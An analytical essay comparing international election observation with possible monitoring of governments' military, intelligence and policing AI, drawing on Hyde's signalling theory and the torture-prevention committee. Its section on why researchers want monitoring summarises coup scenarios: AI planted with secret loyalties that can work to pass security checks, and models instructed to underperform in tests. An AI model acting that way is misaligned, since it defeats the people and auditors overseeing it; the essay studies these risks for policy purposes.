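# Election observation as a model for monitoring state AI power, and where the analogy fails

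## What election observers do, and what monitoring state AI would mean

Election observers are outsiders who systematically gather information about an election and then publish an assessment of it. Most observer organisations share the definition in paragraph 4 of the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*, in the ACE Project's text. It defines observation as gathering information about the laws, processes and institutions of an election, analysing that information impartially, and drawing conclusions about the character of the process. Observers should also offer recommendations where they can, but they must not interfere, and they do not run the election, count the votes or decide who has won.

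International observers attended fewer than 10 per cent of elections in "non-established democracies" in the mid-1980s and 85 per cent by 2004, according to an estimate cited in *International Election Observation*. Bordewich, Davis-Roberts and Carroll wrote it for the Carter Center, an American organisation that sends its own missions. They caution against expecting too much of observers, and describe the core goals as accurate reporting and a show of international interest. Even so, observers are the best-known case of outsiders who judge a sitting government on its own territory and with its consent, which makes them a natural model for anyone who wants outsiders to watch what governments do with artificial intelligence.

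### One mission, from invitation to final report

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 shows the stages of election observation. The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) always waits for an invitation, and the Hungarian authorities sent one. According to SHR Monitor (2026), a publication on security and human rights, ODIHR has at least assessed the need for a mission in all of the OSCE's 57 participating states except the Holy See.

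ODIHR then carried out a needs assessment. From 15 to 19 December 2025, two of its advisers and a colleague from the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly met officials, parties, journalists and civil society groups to decide whether to send a mission and of what kind. ODIHR (2026) reported that everyone they met welcomed observation, and recommended a full mission with 18 long-term and 200 short-term observers. Some elections get less observation. For Latvia's vote of 3 October 2026, ODIHR's *Election assessment mission* (2026) provided for visits to a limited number of polling stations but no systematic observation on election day.

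ODIHR (2026) opened its Hungarian mission on 26 February with 15 international experts in Budapest, and planned to send long-term observers around the country from 7 March. Experts and long-term observers follow candidate registration, campaign money, media coverage and the handling of complaints, which a visitor on polling day cannot see. ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026), which covers the four weeks to 25 March, described a vibrant campaign with frequent personal attacks and increasingly fear-mongering messages.

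On election day the mission had 389 observers from 47 countries, sent by ODIHR and two parliamentary assemblies. They watched voting in 1,431 polling stations and counting in 122. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), published the next day, rated voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations visited. It also found no level playing field, because the ruling party enjoyed systemic advantages that "blurred the line between state and party". A mission that had looked only at polling stations would have described a nearly faultless election. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, whose party had those advantages, still lost and conceded within hours of polls closing.

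The last stage is a final report with recommendations, which ODIHR promised for "some months after" the end of the process. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a partner in the mission, has its own report, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), dated 19 June. Recommendations are advisory, and the April statement listed several from earlier missions that Hungary had left unaddressed, including ones on voting rights and constituency boundaries. ODIHR's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 13 election observations, 1,113 observers and 318 recommendations across all its work that year.

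The Declaration of Principles underlies missions of this kind. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American non-governmental organisation, and the UN's Electoral Assistance Division initiated the work informally in 2001, according to International IDEA's *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*. NDI's *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation (DoP)* lists the Carter Center as the third leader of the drafting. The declaration was launched at the United Nations in October 2005. The number of endorsing organisations had risen from 21 to 54 by December 2025, according to UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025), though some listings still give 55.

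Those endorsers are observer organisations and the international bodies behind them. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly has only expressed "appreciation" for it. The endorsers agree that nobody should organise a mission unless the host issues an invitation in good time, opens every stage of the election without demanding nondisclosure agreements, lets observers travel and publish freely, and does not retaliate against people who talk to them. A government that refuses these terms breaks no law, but it should expect to lose the observers and any credibility their presence would have given the election.

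Citizens who observe their own country's elections have a parallel text, GNDEM's *Declaration of Global Principles*. Their access depends on domestic law, and Hungarian law makes no provision for non-partisan citizen observers. A country can therefore allow international observation without domestic observation, or the reverse. This matters for AI too, since both international and domestic monitors are conceivable.

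### What counts as state AI power

State AI power is what a government can do with AI systems it owns, buys or commands, especially in the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing. A chatbot that answers questions about tax returns is also government AI, but it doesn't give officials a new way to coerce people. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, singles out the same four fields because governments hold exclusive powers in them.

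The military examples from 2026 are the most concrete. Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly played a part in the US raid in Venezuela that targeted Nicolás Maduro and in targeting during the US military engagement with Iran. Forethought gives no detail of what the model did in either operation. Its examples for intelligence and policing are arrangements and legal gaps rather than named operations. An executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War has drawn Congress's attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons. The post also urges lawmakers to close the "data broker loophole", which lets agencies buy personal data they might otherwise need a court's permission to collect. Cheap AI makes such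 data far more useful because a police force no longer needs an analyst for every file.

A monitor here means any body, foreign or domestic, that watches state AI power and reports on it without running the systems. Monitors could investigate quite different things. For a system that proposes targets for air strikes, a monitor could test what the system can do, including how many targets it can find in an hour, how often it errs, and whether it could work without an operator. It could also establish how the armed forces use the system, in which operations, against whom and on whose authority. Or it could examine whom the system obeys, and in particular what happens when a commander's order conflicts with the law.

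Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. A clean record of use is weak evidence about capability, since a government may hold a powerful system in reserve. An army could also measure a system's abilities well and deploy it in court-approved operations without knowing that it would obey someone outside the chain of command.

### Why some researchers want it watched

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the most developed account of what could go wrong. They argue that AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking would add three risk factors for a seizure of power, even in established democracies.

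The risk factor closest to existing politics is a workforce of AI systems loyal to institutional leaders. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. If AI systems that answer to one person do that work, that person no longer depends on other people. In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's account, nobody has to order such systems openly. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to ask for obedience, and designers would struggle to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

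A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group against the system's declared purpose. The person most likely to create one is a senior executive of an AI company, who could order the company's internal AI systems to plant the loyalty in the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass it to the next, and eventually a military would buy a model that had it. Security checks at the time of purchase may come too late, because the system can work to pass them. In April 2025, "AI-Enabled Coups" described doing this to a prominent model unnoticed as very difficult, because it required a lot of technical work by people who could reveal it. Automated AI research would remove the need for those people. Whether auditors could find such a loyalty by examining a model's internals is an open technical problem.

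The remaining risk factor, exclusive access to powerful systems, can arise without robots in the army. Rising costs may leave only a few organisations able to build the best AI, and a handful of executives or officials within them could reserve the strongest versions for themselves on grounds of security. Such a group might break into military systems, design weapons without employing engineers, or get far better political and legal advice than its opponents. It could also hide how capable its systems are, for example by instructing a model to underperform in tests.

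The factors reinforce one another. AI systems openly loyal to a company's chief executive could plant secret loyalties in the products the company sells, and exclusive access to the best AI would make this harder for anyone else to detect.

This argument is based entirely on scenarios. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar state that all the risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in early 2025, and that the two concerning loyalty also depend on wide deployment in governments or armies. A reader who doubts that AI will outperform the best human strategists and weapons designers has little reason to expect a coup of this kind. But the case for acting early does not require certainty. Safeguards must exist before the capability does, because a leader who already holds the power could remove many of them.

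Even if the coup scenarios are unconvincing, a more modest worry remains. Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, or carry them out so slowly that the orders fail, and automation removes the people who might do so. Forethought's policy post cites South Korea in 2024, when various commanders refused orders after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. According to the post, these refusals "probably prevented a greater catastrophe".

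One case cannot establish how strong this check is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and the leaders of each found enough people to carry it out. But a check that often fails may still deter leaders from unlawful acts, because they cannot know in advance who will obey. Designers could try to recreate the check by training government AI systems to follow the law and not merely instructions. Someone would then have to verify that the training had worked, which would again require monitoring.

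Existing watchdogs are poorly placed to monitor state AI. AI companies often cannot see what a government does with their models, because the contracts require them to retain no data. Legislatures often lack both access and technical staff. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that all six democratic states it examines have oversight bodies with privileged access to classified material, but that statutes generally bar those bodies from particular operations while they are under way. However, Forethought's post points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than human officials, because they can leave a written record of their reasoning and actions. That record is a safeguard only if someone outside the chain of command has the right to read it.

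### The analogy as an argument

No one appears to have published a developed proposal to apply the election model to state AI, so the argument here is a reconstruction, not a particular author's position. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* makes the related proposal that governments notify their own legislatures of military AI use. Forethought's post calls for a civil society watchdog that would track procurement, file freedom of information requests and publish what it finds. The watchdog would work from outside, with no invitation and no right of entry. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, propose the reverse, that governments measure and monitor the AI that others build.

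Put as premises, the analogy runs as follows.

1. Election observation constrains sitting governments.
2. It does so because of certain features of elections and of observer missions.
3. A monitor of state AI power could have those features too.
4. Such a monitor could therefore constrain what governments do with AI.

The first premise concerns the effects of election observation. One example is the Philippine presidential election of 1986, in which the citizen group NAMFREL fielded 500,000 volunteers. Bordewich and her co-authors write that its exposure of fraud contributed significantly to the fall of Ferdinand Marcos. The argument depends most on the premise about features, because without it the success of election observers would give no guidance on how to design anything else. That premise leaves open whether the features work singly or only together. Freedom to publish, for example,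 is of little use to a mission that saw nothing. The claim that a monitor of AI "could have" the features covers both the possibility that state AI already resembles elections in the relevant respect and the possibility that governments might create the resemblance by statute or treaty.

Observers negotiate some of these features, which the Declaration of Principles lists: the invitation, the freedom to publish, and the mission's independence from the host's money and influence. Other features are part of elections themselves, such as voting on an announced day in places the public can find, so the Declaration, endorsed at the United Nations in 2005, did not need to require them. In Hungary, the election office even posted preliminary results for each polling station from eight o'clock on election night, so anyone could compare them with the total. The standard ODIHR used to judge the election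 also existed beforehand, mainly in commitments that the participating states had accepted in Copenhagen in 1990.

| Feature | In election observation | Counterpart for state AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The host government asks observers in ahead of the vote | A government consents to a monitor |
| Fixed date | Everyone knows the day of the vote in advance | A known time at which to look |
| Countable public sites | Officials list the polling stations, and observers may enter them | A complete list of systems, and entry to the places that run them |
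| Free publication | The mission publishes without the host's approval | The monitor publishes without the government's approval |
| Checkable results | Others can add up the figures from each polling station | Others can test what a government claims about a system |
| Agreed standard | States have already accepted rules for elections | States have already accepted rules for their own use of AI |
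| Independence | Observers take no money from the host and have no stake in the result | The monitor depends on the government for neither money nor staff |

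## Why governments invite observers, and whether they would for AI

Election observers come by invitation, and governments that rig their elections have invited them for decades despite the risk of being caught. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, the political scientist Susan Hyde (2011) set out to explain why. Her explanation also helps predict whether governments would let a monitor look at their AI.

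### The invitation as proof of honesty

Hyde uses an idea from economics to explain why governments invite observers. A buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will offer a low price for either, so the owner of a good car needs a way to prove its quality. A warranty can do this because it costs more to offer on a bad car. Governments that wanted aid, investment, trade deals or membership of international organisations faced a similar problem once powerful states began to favour democracies. Foreigners could not easily tell a leader who meant to hold a fair election from one who only promised to. Inviting observers showed the difference, because a leader who planned fraud would have to commit it in front of them.

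In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the Organization of American States and the United Nations to observe an election, and both declined because they had no facilities for it. José Figueres of Costa Rica was among the first leaders on record to invite observers, and the practice began in countries whose elections were relatively clean. As the rewards for inviting observers grew, above all after the Cold War, leaders with no intention of risking defeat began to do the same. Robert Mugabe, Slobodan Milošević and Alberto Fujimori all sought reputable observers.

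By the end of the 1990s, people took a government's refusal to admit election observers as an admission of cheating. Egypt let opposition candidates stand for president for the first time in 2005 but kept observers out, which critics called proof that the vote would be no better than earlier ones. After Iran's disputed election of 2009, Barack Obama said that without international observers "we can't say definitively what happened at polling places".

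Hyde's data cover 1,759 elections in 157 countries between 1960 and 2006. Invitations kept spreading even as critical observer reports became common. Such reports would have been rare if leaders had invited observers only when they had nothing to hide. The pattern fits the idea that cheats copied honest governments. It would also fit the simpler explanation that donors demanded observers, but Hyde argues that powerful states had expressed a general preference for democracy without specifying how a government should prove it was democratic.

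### A small model

Suppose, for illustration, that a reputation for honesty is worth 3 to any government. An honest government loses 1 by inviting observers, mostly in sovereignty. A cheating government would lose 5, because it must also hide its fraud from people who are looking for it and may suffer a damning report. Inviting observers therefore leaves the honest government better off by 2 and would leave the cheating one worse off by 2, so only the honest one invites them. An invitation distinguishes honest governments from cheating ones whenever the value of the reputation is greater than the honest government's loss and less than the cheating government's.

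Suppose also that outsiders think, before any invitations go out, that 40 governments in 100 are honest. With a reward of 3, all 40 honest governments and no others invite observers, so outsiders can tell that any government that refuses is cheating.

If the reward rises to 6, cheats invite observers too, so outsiders can no longer use an invitation to tell honest governments from cheats and have to rely on the observers' report. If observers catch 60 per cent of cheats, 24 of the 60 cheats get a clean report, as do all 40 honest governments. A clean report raises the probability that a government is honest from 40 per cent to 62.5 per cent (40 out of 64).

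Hyde's formal version shows where the cheat's higher cost comes from. An honest incumbent invites observers when

A > Y / p

where A is the reward for recognition as a democrat, Y is the cost to sovereignty, and p is the chance of winning fairly. The chance of winning matters because a leader who loses office cannot collect the reward. A cheat invites when

A > (Y + c(1) − c(0)) / (q(1 − r))

where c(1) − c(0) is the extra cost of committing fraud in front of observers, q is the chance of winning with fraud, and r is the chance that observers find evidence of it. The costs of 1 and 5 above follow if both incumbents are certain to win, Y is 1, the extra cost of fraud is 1, and r is 0.6. The cheat's threshold is then 2 divided by 0.4.

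This model covers a single election, so it does not include the slow change in expectations that made refusing observers look like an admission of guilt. Hyde relies on the historical record for that part of the argument.

### Adding the cost of disclosure

For AI, an honest government uses its systems within the law, and a cheat hides abuse. Inviting monitors exposes both to a loss that the host of an election does not face, because a monitor of military AI might reveal to rivals what the armed forces can do. If this adds 4 to each government's loss from inviting monitors, the total becomes 5 for the honest government and 9 for the cheat. (In Hyde's formula, the reward needed for a cheat to invite monitors rises further, to 15, because a cheat who gets caught suffers the loss from disclosure and gets no reward.) With a reward of 3, neither government invites monitors. Outsiders still think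 that 40 governments in 100 are honest, because both kinds have refused.

| Case | Reward | Honest government's cost | Cheat's cost | Who invites | What a refusal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, modest reward | 3 | 1 | 5 | Honest only | The government is a cheat |
| Election, large reward | 6 | 1 | 5 | Both | Neither type has a reason to refuse |
| Military AI, modest reward | 3 | 5 | 9 | Nobody | Nothing |
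| Military AI, large reward | 6 | 5 | 9 | Honest only | The government is a cheat |

Outsiders can badly misread a government's resistance to inspection, as they did with Iraq. In another example of her theory, Hyde argues that Saddam Hussein's resistance to weapons inspectors looked like guilt because governments with no illegal weapons are expected to let inspectors in. George W. Bush told Congress in 2002 that Iraq had "something to hide from the civilized world". Iraq did not have the weapons, but according to Hyde, Hussein wanted rivals and his own public to believe that it did. Governments could have a similar reason to keep military AI secret. Disclosure would deprive an army with excellent AI of surprise, but it could do as much harm to a weak army by showing enemies how poor its AI was. A refusal to open military AI to observers is therefore not proof of abuse.

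In the model, a government may still invite observers if the reward is large enough. With a reward of 6, the honest government accepts observers while the cheat still refuses. Allies might offer advanced chips, intelligence or a place in joint operations to governments that open their systems. But an ally can ask for a private briefing instead, which reassures the ally and leaves the public no better informed. Hyde's theory also assumes that weaker states seek benefits from stronger ones, whereas the governments with the most powerful AI are largely the ones that provide such benefits, and few others have anything comparable to offer them. Rewards should work better on countries that have to buy their chips and models from abroad.

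Governments could also disclose much of their AI with little harm. A foreign army would learn almost nothing useful from the error rate of software that flags welfare claims or matches faces in police photographs. Fraudsters and suspects might use some of the details to avoid detection, but if the extra cost is 1 instead of 4, the honest government bears a total cost of 2 and invites the monitor. Policing and welfare are therefore sensible places to begin. But a government could earn a reputation for openness there while keeping its armed forces closed, even though an army of obedient machines is the greatest danger in the coup scenarios.

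Even for military AI, the risk of disclosure depends on what the monitor asks. An enemy would benefit from knowing how many targets a system can find in an hour. It would benefit less from knowing whether the system would refuse an order to fire on its own country's parliament, and a government might even want others to know that. An enemy who knew exactly when a system refuses orders could still try to trigger a refusal in battle. But governments would have less reason to refuse a monitor that asked only about obedience than one that wanted a full account of capabilities.

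A low barrier is useful only if the monitor can detect abuse. Hyde argues that the early observers' failures helped election observation spread, because cheats would never have invited observers who caught everyone. A weak AI monitor might likewise attract governments that would reject a strong one, and then improve with practice. But it might be unable to catch anyone, for example if a secret loyalty is well hidden. In the election example, that would lower the cheat's threshold for inviting observers from 5 to 2, so the cheat would invite them at a reward of 3 and always receive a clean report. Such a monitor would be worse than none if people believed its reports.

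### The American refusal of 2026

The United States recently declined to invite OSCE election observers, and its refusal was hard to interpret. The country had invited the OSCE to every federal election since 2002, including the 2018 midterms during Donald Trump's first term. *These international observers have monitored US elections for decades* (Cohen, 2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that ODIHR was still waiting for an invitation to the midterms of 3 November. A week later ODIHR (2026) and the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly expressed regret at the decision not to invite them, the first such decision after 12 observed federal elections. They said it was "not in line with the commitments" in the Copenhagen Document of 1990, in which all participating states agreed to invite observers from one another.

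The administration gave two reasons for excluding OSCE observers from the U.S. midterms. A State Department official, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US joins Russia, Belarus*, said the OSCE should spend its limited resources on countries where observers would make more of a difference. The White House appealed to sovereignty. Its spokesperson said that "American elections will be administered, participated in, and observed by American citizens" (Heilprin 2026, *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*). The resource argument is weak because ODIHR could have sent a small mission. Any state could make the sovereignty argument at any election, so accepting it would nullify the commitment to invite observers.

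Many people read the refusal as Hyde's theory predicts. According to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), Washington was copying behaviour for which it had long criticised Russia, most recently in 2024. Dan Baer, a former US ambassador to the OSCE, told the news channel MS NOW that countries usually refuse observers when they know their elections are corrupt. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Won't International Observers Monitor the 2026 U.S. Midterm Elections?* (2026) reprinted his remarks. The Swiss journalist Fredy Gsteiger, interviewed for Swissinfo's *What’s behind the US decision not to invite OSCE election observers* (2026), thought it not implausible that the administration wanted to clear the way for manipulation. He added that Republicans could more easily dispute a defeat if the OSCE had not judged the vote fair.

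Judith Kelley, a political scientist at Duke University, disagreed about the signal. She told Cohen that an invitation would have been more surprising, given the administration's attitude to international organisations, and that its absence "doesn't send any new signals". Washington's dealings with the OSCE also showed this attitude. In December, Washington had demanded that the OSCE cut its annual budget by at least 15 million euros, according to ZDFheute's *US-Zwischenwahlen in den USA* (2026), and Gsteiger said Washington had spent months trying to have the OSCE's report on the 2020 election withdrawn.

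The worst fears about the election did not come true. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reported on election night that tens of millions of people had voted without widespread disruption. The Justice Department had planned to send about 1,000 of its own monitors, and many local officials feared they would interfere. By that evening NPR knew of no interference with voting, although New Mexico had complained that some monitors were questioning voters. Republicans lost both houses of Congress, and Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. Many defeated Republican candidates conceded, according to Boston 25 News' *Alaskans wait for more votes in US Senate and governor’s races*.

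Certification was calm as well. No Arizona county tried to avoid certifying, unlike in 2020 and 2022 (KJZZ, *Arizona’s leaders certify midterm results. Counties don't claim fraud*, 2026). Michigan's board of two Democrats and two Republicans voted unanimously to certify (CBS News, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results*, 2026). Utah's board was also unanimous. In the months before, the Justice Department had sued the state's lieutenant governor for voters' personal data and threatened to prosecute her. She told FOX 13 News that election day had been "really smooth" (*Utah's Board of Canvassers certifies the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

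None of this shows what the administration intended in September. One expert on misinformation suggested that claims of fraud spread less than usual because the Democrats had won in so many places, and they might have spread more after a close result. But anyone who took the missing invitation as a forecast of a stolen election would have been wrong. A possible reason, based on the small model, is that the United States gives out the kind of rewards Hyde describes and has little need to earn them, while this administration saw serious drawbacks in admitting any international body. A government in that position refuses observers whether or not it plans to cheat, and a leading AI power is predicted to be in the same position.

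The refusal also had few consequences. Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE, had urged Washington in bilateral talks to let the mission go ahead. When that failed, ODIHR and the Parliamentary Assembly publicly expressed regret and offered to observe future elections.

Americans could still check their election without the OSCE. *New Mexico observers report ‘generally smooth’ 2026 election* (Lohmann, 2026) describes how 260 observers from a non-profit group funded by the Carter Center watched the process in that state alone. Michigan's canvassers compared the unofficial results with the printed tapes from the counting machines. Military AI has no such alternative checks, because a government that turns away an outside monitor usually controls every other record of what its systems did.

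### Consent given once

The Copenhagen Document contains a general promise to invite observers, but each election still needs its own invitation, so a government can exclude observers by not sending one. Hansen, in *No Watchdogs Allowed*, lists several governments that have kept observers out, none of which formally renounced the promise. Russia sent ODIHR no invitation in 2024, and Belarus has sent none since 2020. Georgia invited ODIHR less than a month before its 2025 local elections, too late for credible observation, and delays in accreditation forced ODIHR to cancel its 2025 mission to Tajikistan.

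Under standing access, a state grants a right to enter or inspect once, by treaty or statute, and the right continues unless the state takes some public step to end it. Some domestic oversight bodies have this kind of access by statute. The best international example is the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), which is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union.

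Under Article 2 of the CPT's 1987 founding convention, each party must permit visits to any place where a public authority deprives people of their liberty. This includes prisons, police cells, immigration centres and psychiatric hospitals that hold patients against their will. The committee visits every party periodically and makes extra visits when it sees a need. It must notify the government before a visit, but Article 8 sets no minimum notice period and the visit can proceed without a reply. The delegation can then enter any place of detention at any time, move freely inside and interview detainees in private.

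A government may object only in exceptional circumstances, and only to the timing of a visit or a particular place. Article 9 lists the permitted grounds, including national defence and public safety. The government and the committee must then immediately discuss how the committee can do its work, so an objection can delay a visit without cancelling the committee's right to make it.

After a visit, the committee sends the government a report with recommendations. Article 11 keeps the report confidential unless the government asks for its publication. Many do, and some have agreed in advance to publish every report. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the committee's sanction is a public statement, which Article 10 allows by a two-thirds majority once the government has had a chance to respond. The first such statement, in 1992, concerned Turkey. The committee has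 issued few since, four of them about Russia's conduct in Chechnya.

Confidentiality makes this easier for states to accept. In the model, if it reduced the harm from disclosing military AI from 4 to 1, an honest government would lose 2 in total and agree at a reward of 3, while a cheating one would lose 6 and refuse. The reward was also unusually large in the CPT's case. From the 1990s the Council of Europe expected new members to ratify the torture convention, so a government that wanted the benefits of membership had to accept the visits.

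The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia remained bound by the torture convention. On 29 September 2025 Vladimir Putin signed a law to withdraw from it. Russian officials complained that the Council had blocked the election of a new Russian member to the committee. The United States had only to withhold a letter, but Russia needed a vote in parliament and, under Article 22, had to give twelve months' notice, so its obligations could not end before October 2026.

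These obstacles made Russia's exit visible and slow, but they did not prevent it. Being a party had not guaranteed cooperation either, since Russia allowed only a few reports on its prisons to be published in more than two decades. It left after losing the membership that had been its reward for joining, which suggests that standing access lasts longest when it comes with something a government still wants.

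A CPT for military AI would face a harder problem with secrecy. Confidentiality keeps a report from the public, but the inspectors still see everything, and in an international body some of them come from rival states. A foreign army might learn a great deal from a visit to the computers that plan air strikes, whereas it would learn very little from a prison visit. The torture convention treats national defence as an exceptional ground for objecting, but governments would raise it every time.

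### What states have agreed to have examined

So far, governments have kept military AI out of the main international arrangements on AI. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research in an annual report. Its founding resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, and even there it has no power to inspect a government's systems.

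The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, goes further because it covers the use of AI by public authorities. Parties must set up their own oversight and report on what they have done to apply the convention. But under Article 3, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention gives no outside body the job of checking whether they do. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it did not have them a year after opening for signature.

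The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law with regulators to enforce it, but Article 2 exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them, including a private contractor working for an army.

Through these exclusions, governments have refused rules and outside scrutiny roughly where rivals might learn a lot from disclosure. They have accepted rules and some scrutiny where rivals would learn little. The word "exclusively" limits the AI Act's exemption, however. If a police force and an intelligence service use the same face recognition system, the Act covers the police's use but not the intelligence service's.

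## A scheduled election and a permanent capability

A government that agreed to have its AI examined would still have to agree with the monitor on when. Election observers seldom have this problem because an election has a public date. Much of what they do well depends on that date, and a capability that exists all year has no such date.

### What the date does for observers

The Declaration of Principles, as reproduced by the ACE Project, asks hosts to invite observers early enough for them to analyse every important part of the process. A mission can work out what "early enough" means only because it knows when people will vote. ODIHR's advisers were in Budapest 118 days before the Hungarian election, which left time to recruit observers for a specific weekend in April.

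The date also lets an organisation concentrate its staff. In Hungary on 12 April, 389 observers watched voting in 1,431 polling stations. Their 389 days of work amount to less than a year's work for two full-time inspectors, at about 220 working days each, but two inspectors could not have covered that many stations in one day. The count leaves out the experts and long-term observers, who stayed for weeks.

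An election also gives observers a deadline. ODIHR published its preliminary statement on Hungary the day after the vote, while people were still forming a view of the result. A government could not delay this scrutiny without delaying the election.

A government also needs other people's acceptance during election week. The winner wants the loser to concede and foreign governments to recognise the result, and a damning statement from observers makes both less likely.

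An intelligence agency that owns a system for searching intercepted messages has it all the time, so monitors have no obvious date to assemble and no deadline for their verdict. The agency can say for months that the system isn't ready for inspection. Its director doesn't need immediate public acceptance, so the agency can set a critical report aside.

### Growth between visits

The simplest substitute for an election date is a regular inspection, perhaps once a year. Its value depends on how much changes between visits. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and inspectors come every *T* months, it grows between visits by a factor of

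2^(T/d)

One measure of AI capability that has grown in roughly this way is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at about four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, a research non-profit. The figure falls to four months when Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, is included. For its own hacking tasks, AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

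| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Anthropic, and AISI's reading of METR's data with Claude Mythos Preview included | 8 times | 64 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 7 months | The earlier trend, according to Anthropic | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 8 months | AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 2.8 times | 8 times |

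Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of 12 hours, eight times as long. An inspector who had tested the first model would have needed new tests for the second.

The same arithmetic applies to the delay between a visit and a report. ODIHR's final reports can take months without much harm, because the elections they describe are over. If a report on an AI system took four months to write and the doubling time were also four months, the best systems could handle tasks twice as long by the time it was published. Over a four-year parliamentary term, the formula gives a factor of 4,096, though this is not a forecast. Elections change slowly enough that ODIHR could return to Hungary and find its old recommendations still unaddressed.

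The length of task a model can complete doesn't directly measure the political power it gives a state. A model that can write software for 12 hours without help doesn't let a police force watch eight times as many people as one that can do it for 90 minutes, because surveillance also depends on cameras, data, computers, staff and courts. Power may also grow unevenly as models improve. A model could improve for years without replacing a single analyst, then replace a whole department after one more improvement.

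The trend may also fail to hold. AISI warns that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Its estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can barely measure those models. But growth could be faster than estimated as well as slower. A monitor that set its schedule in November 2025 using AISI's estimate at the time would have expected growth of 2.8 times in a year, but three months later the estimate implied 5.9 times.

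Government staff do not always have the best AI model at work. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), an American official says that 20 minutes with a paid AI subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the delay between public release and government access can be short. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. Its author, who works for the part of Google that sells to governments, calls this unprecedented.

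### How fast a government can put AI into use

Both the capability of an AI system and the number of people using it can change between inspections. The best public figures on use are for GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models. Officials describe a rise from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in six months, but the two figures they quote do not measure the same thing.

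These figures come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who spoke in Washington on 12 June 2026. In the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), he says the whole department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, before GenAI.mil had taken hold. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy of his, later gave the same number for the start of Donald Trump's second term, almost a year before Michael's date. The number may also be too low. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that about 700,000 people across the Pentagon used an earlier tool called NIPRGPT. If so, the number of people who had tried such a tool roughly doubled by June, whereas Michael's figures imply a nineteenfold increase.

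Michael said that the 1.5 million were "using AI every day", which is almost certainly wrong. Two weeks later the Pentagon's AI office said that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the platform since its launch (CDAO, 2026). In September Mazol put that running total at 1.7 million and the number of near-daily users at about half a million.

The number of users did not double steadily either. GenAI.mil had already passed a million users by 9 February, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million in April, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly 1.7 million by early July. The total then seemed to level off. But two days after Mazol said that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*,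 reported another official's claim of more than 2 million in a single week. At least one of the two figures must be out of date or be based on a different measure.

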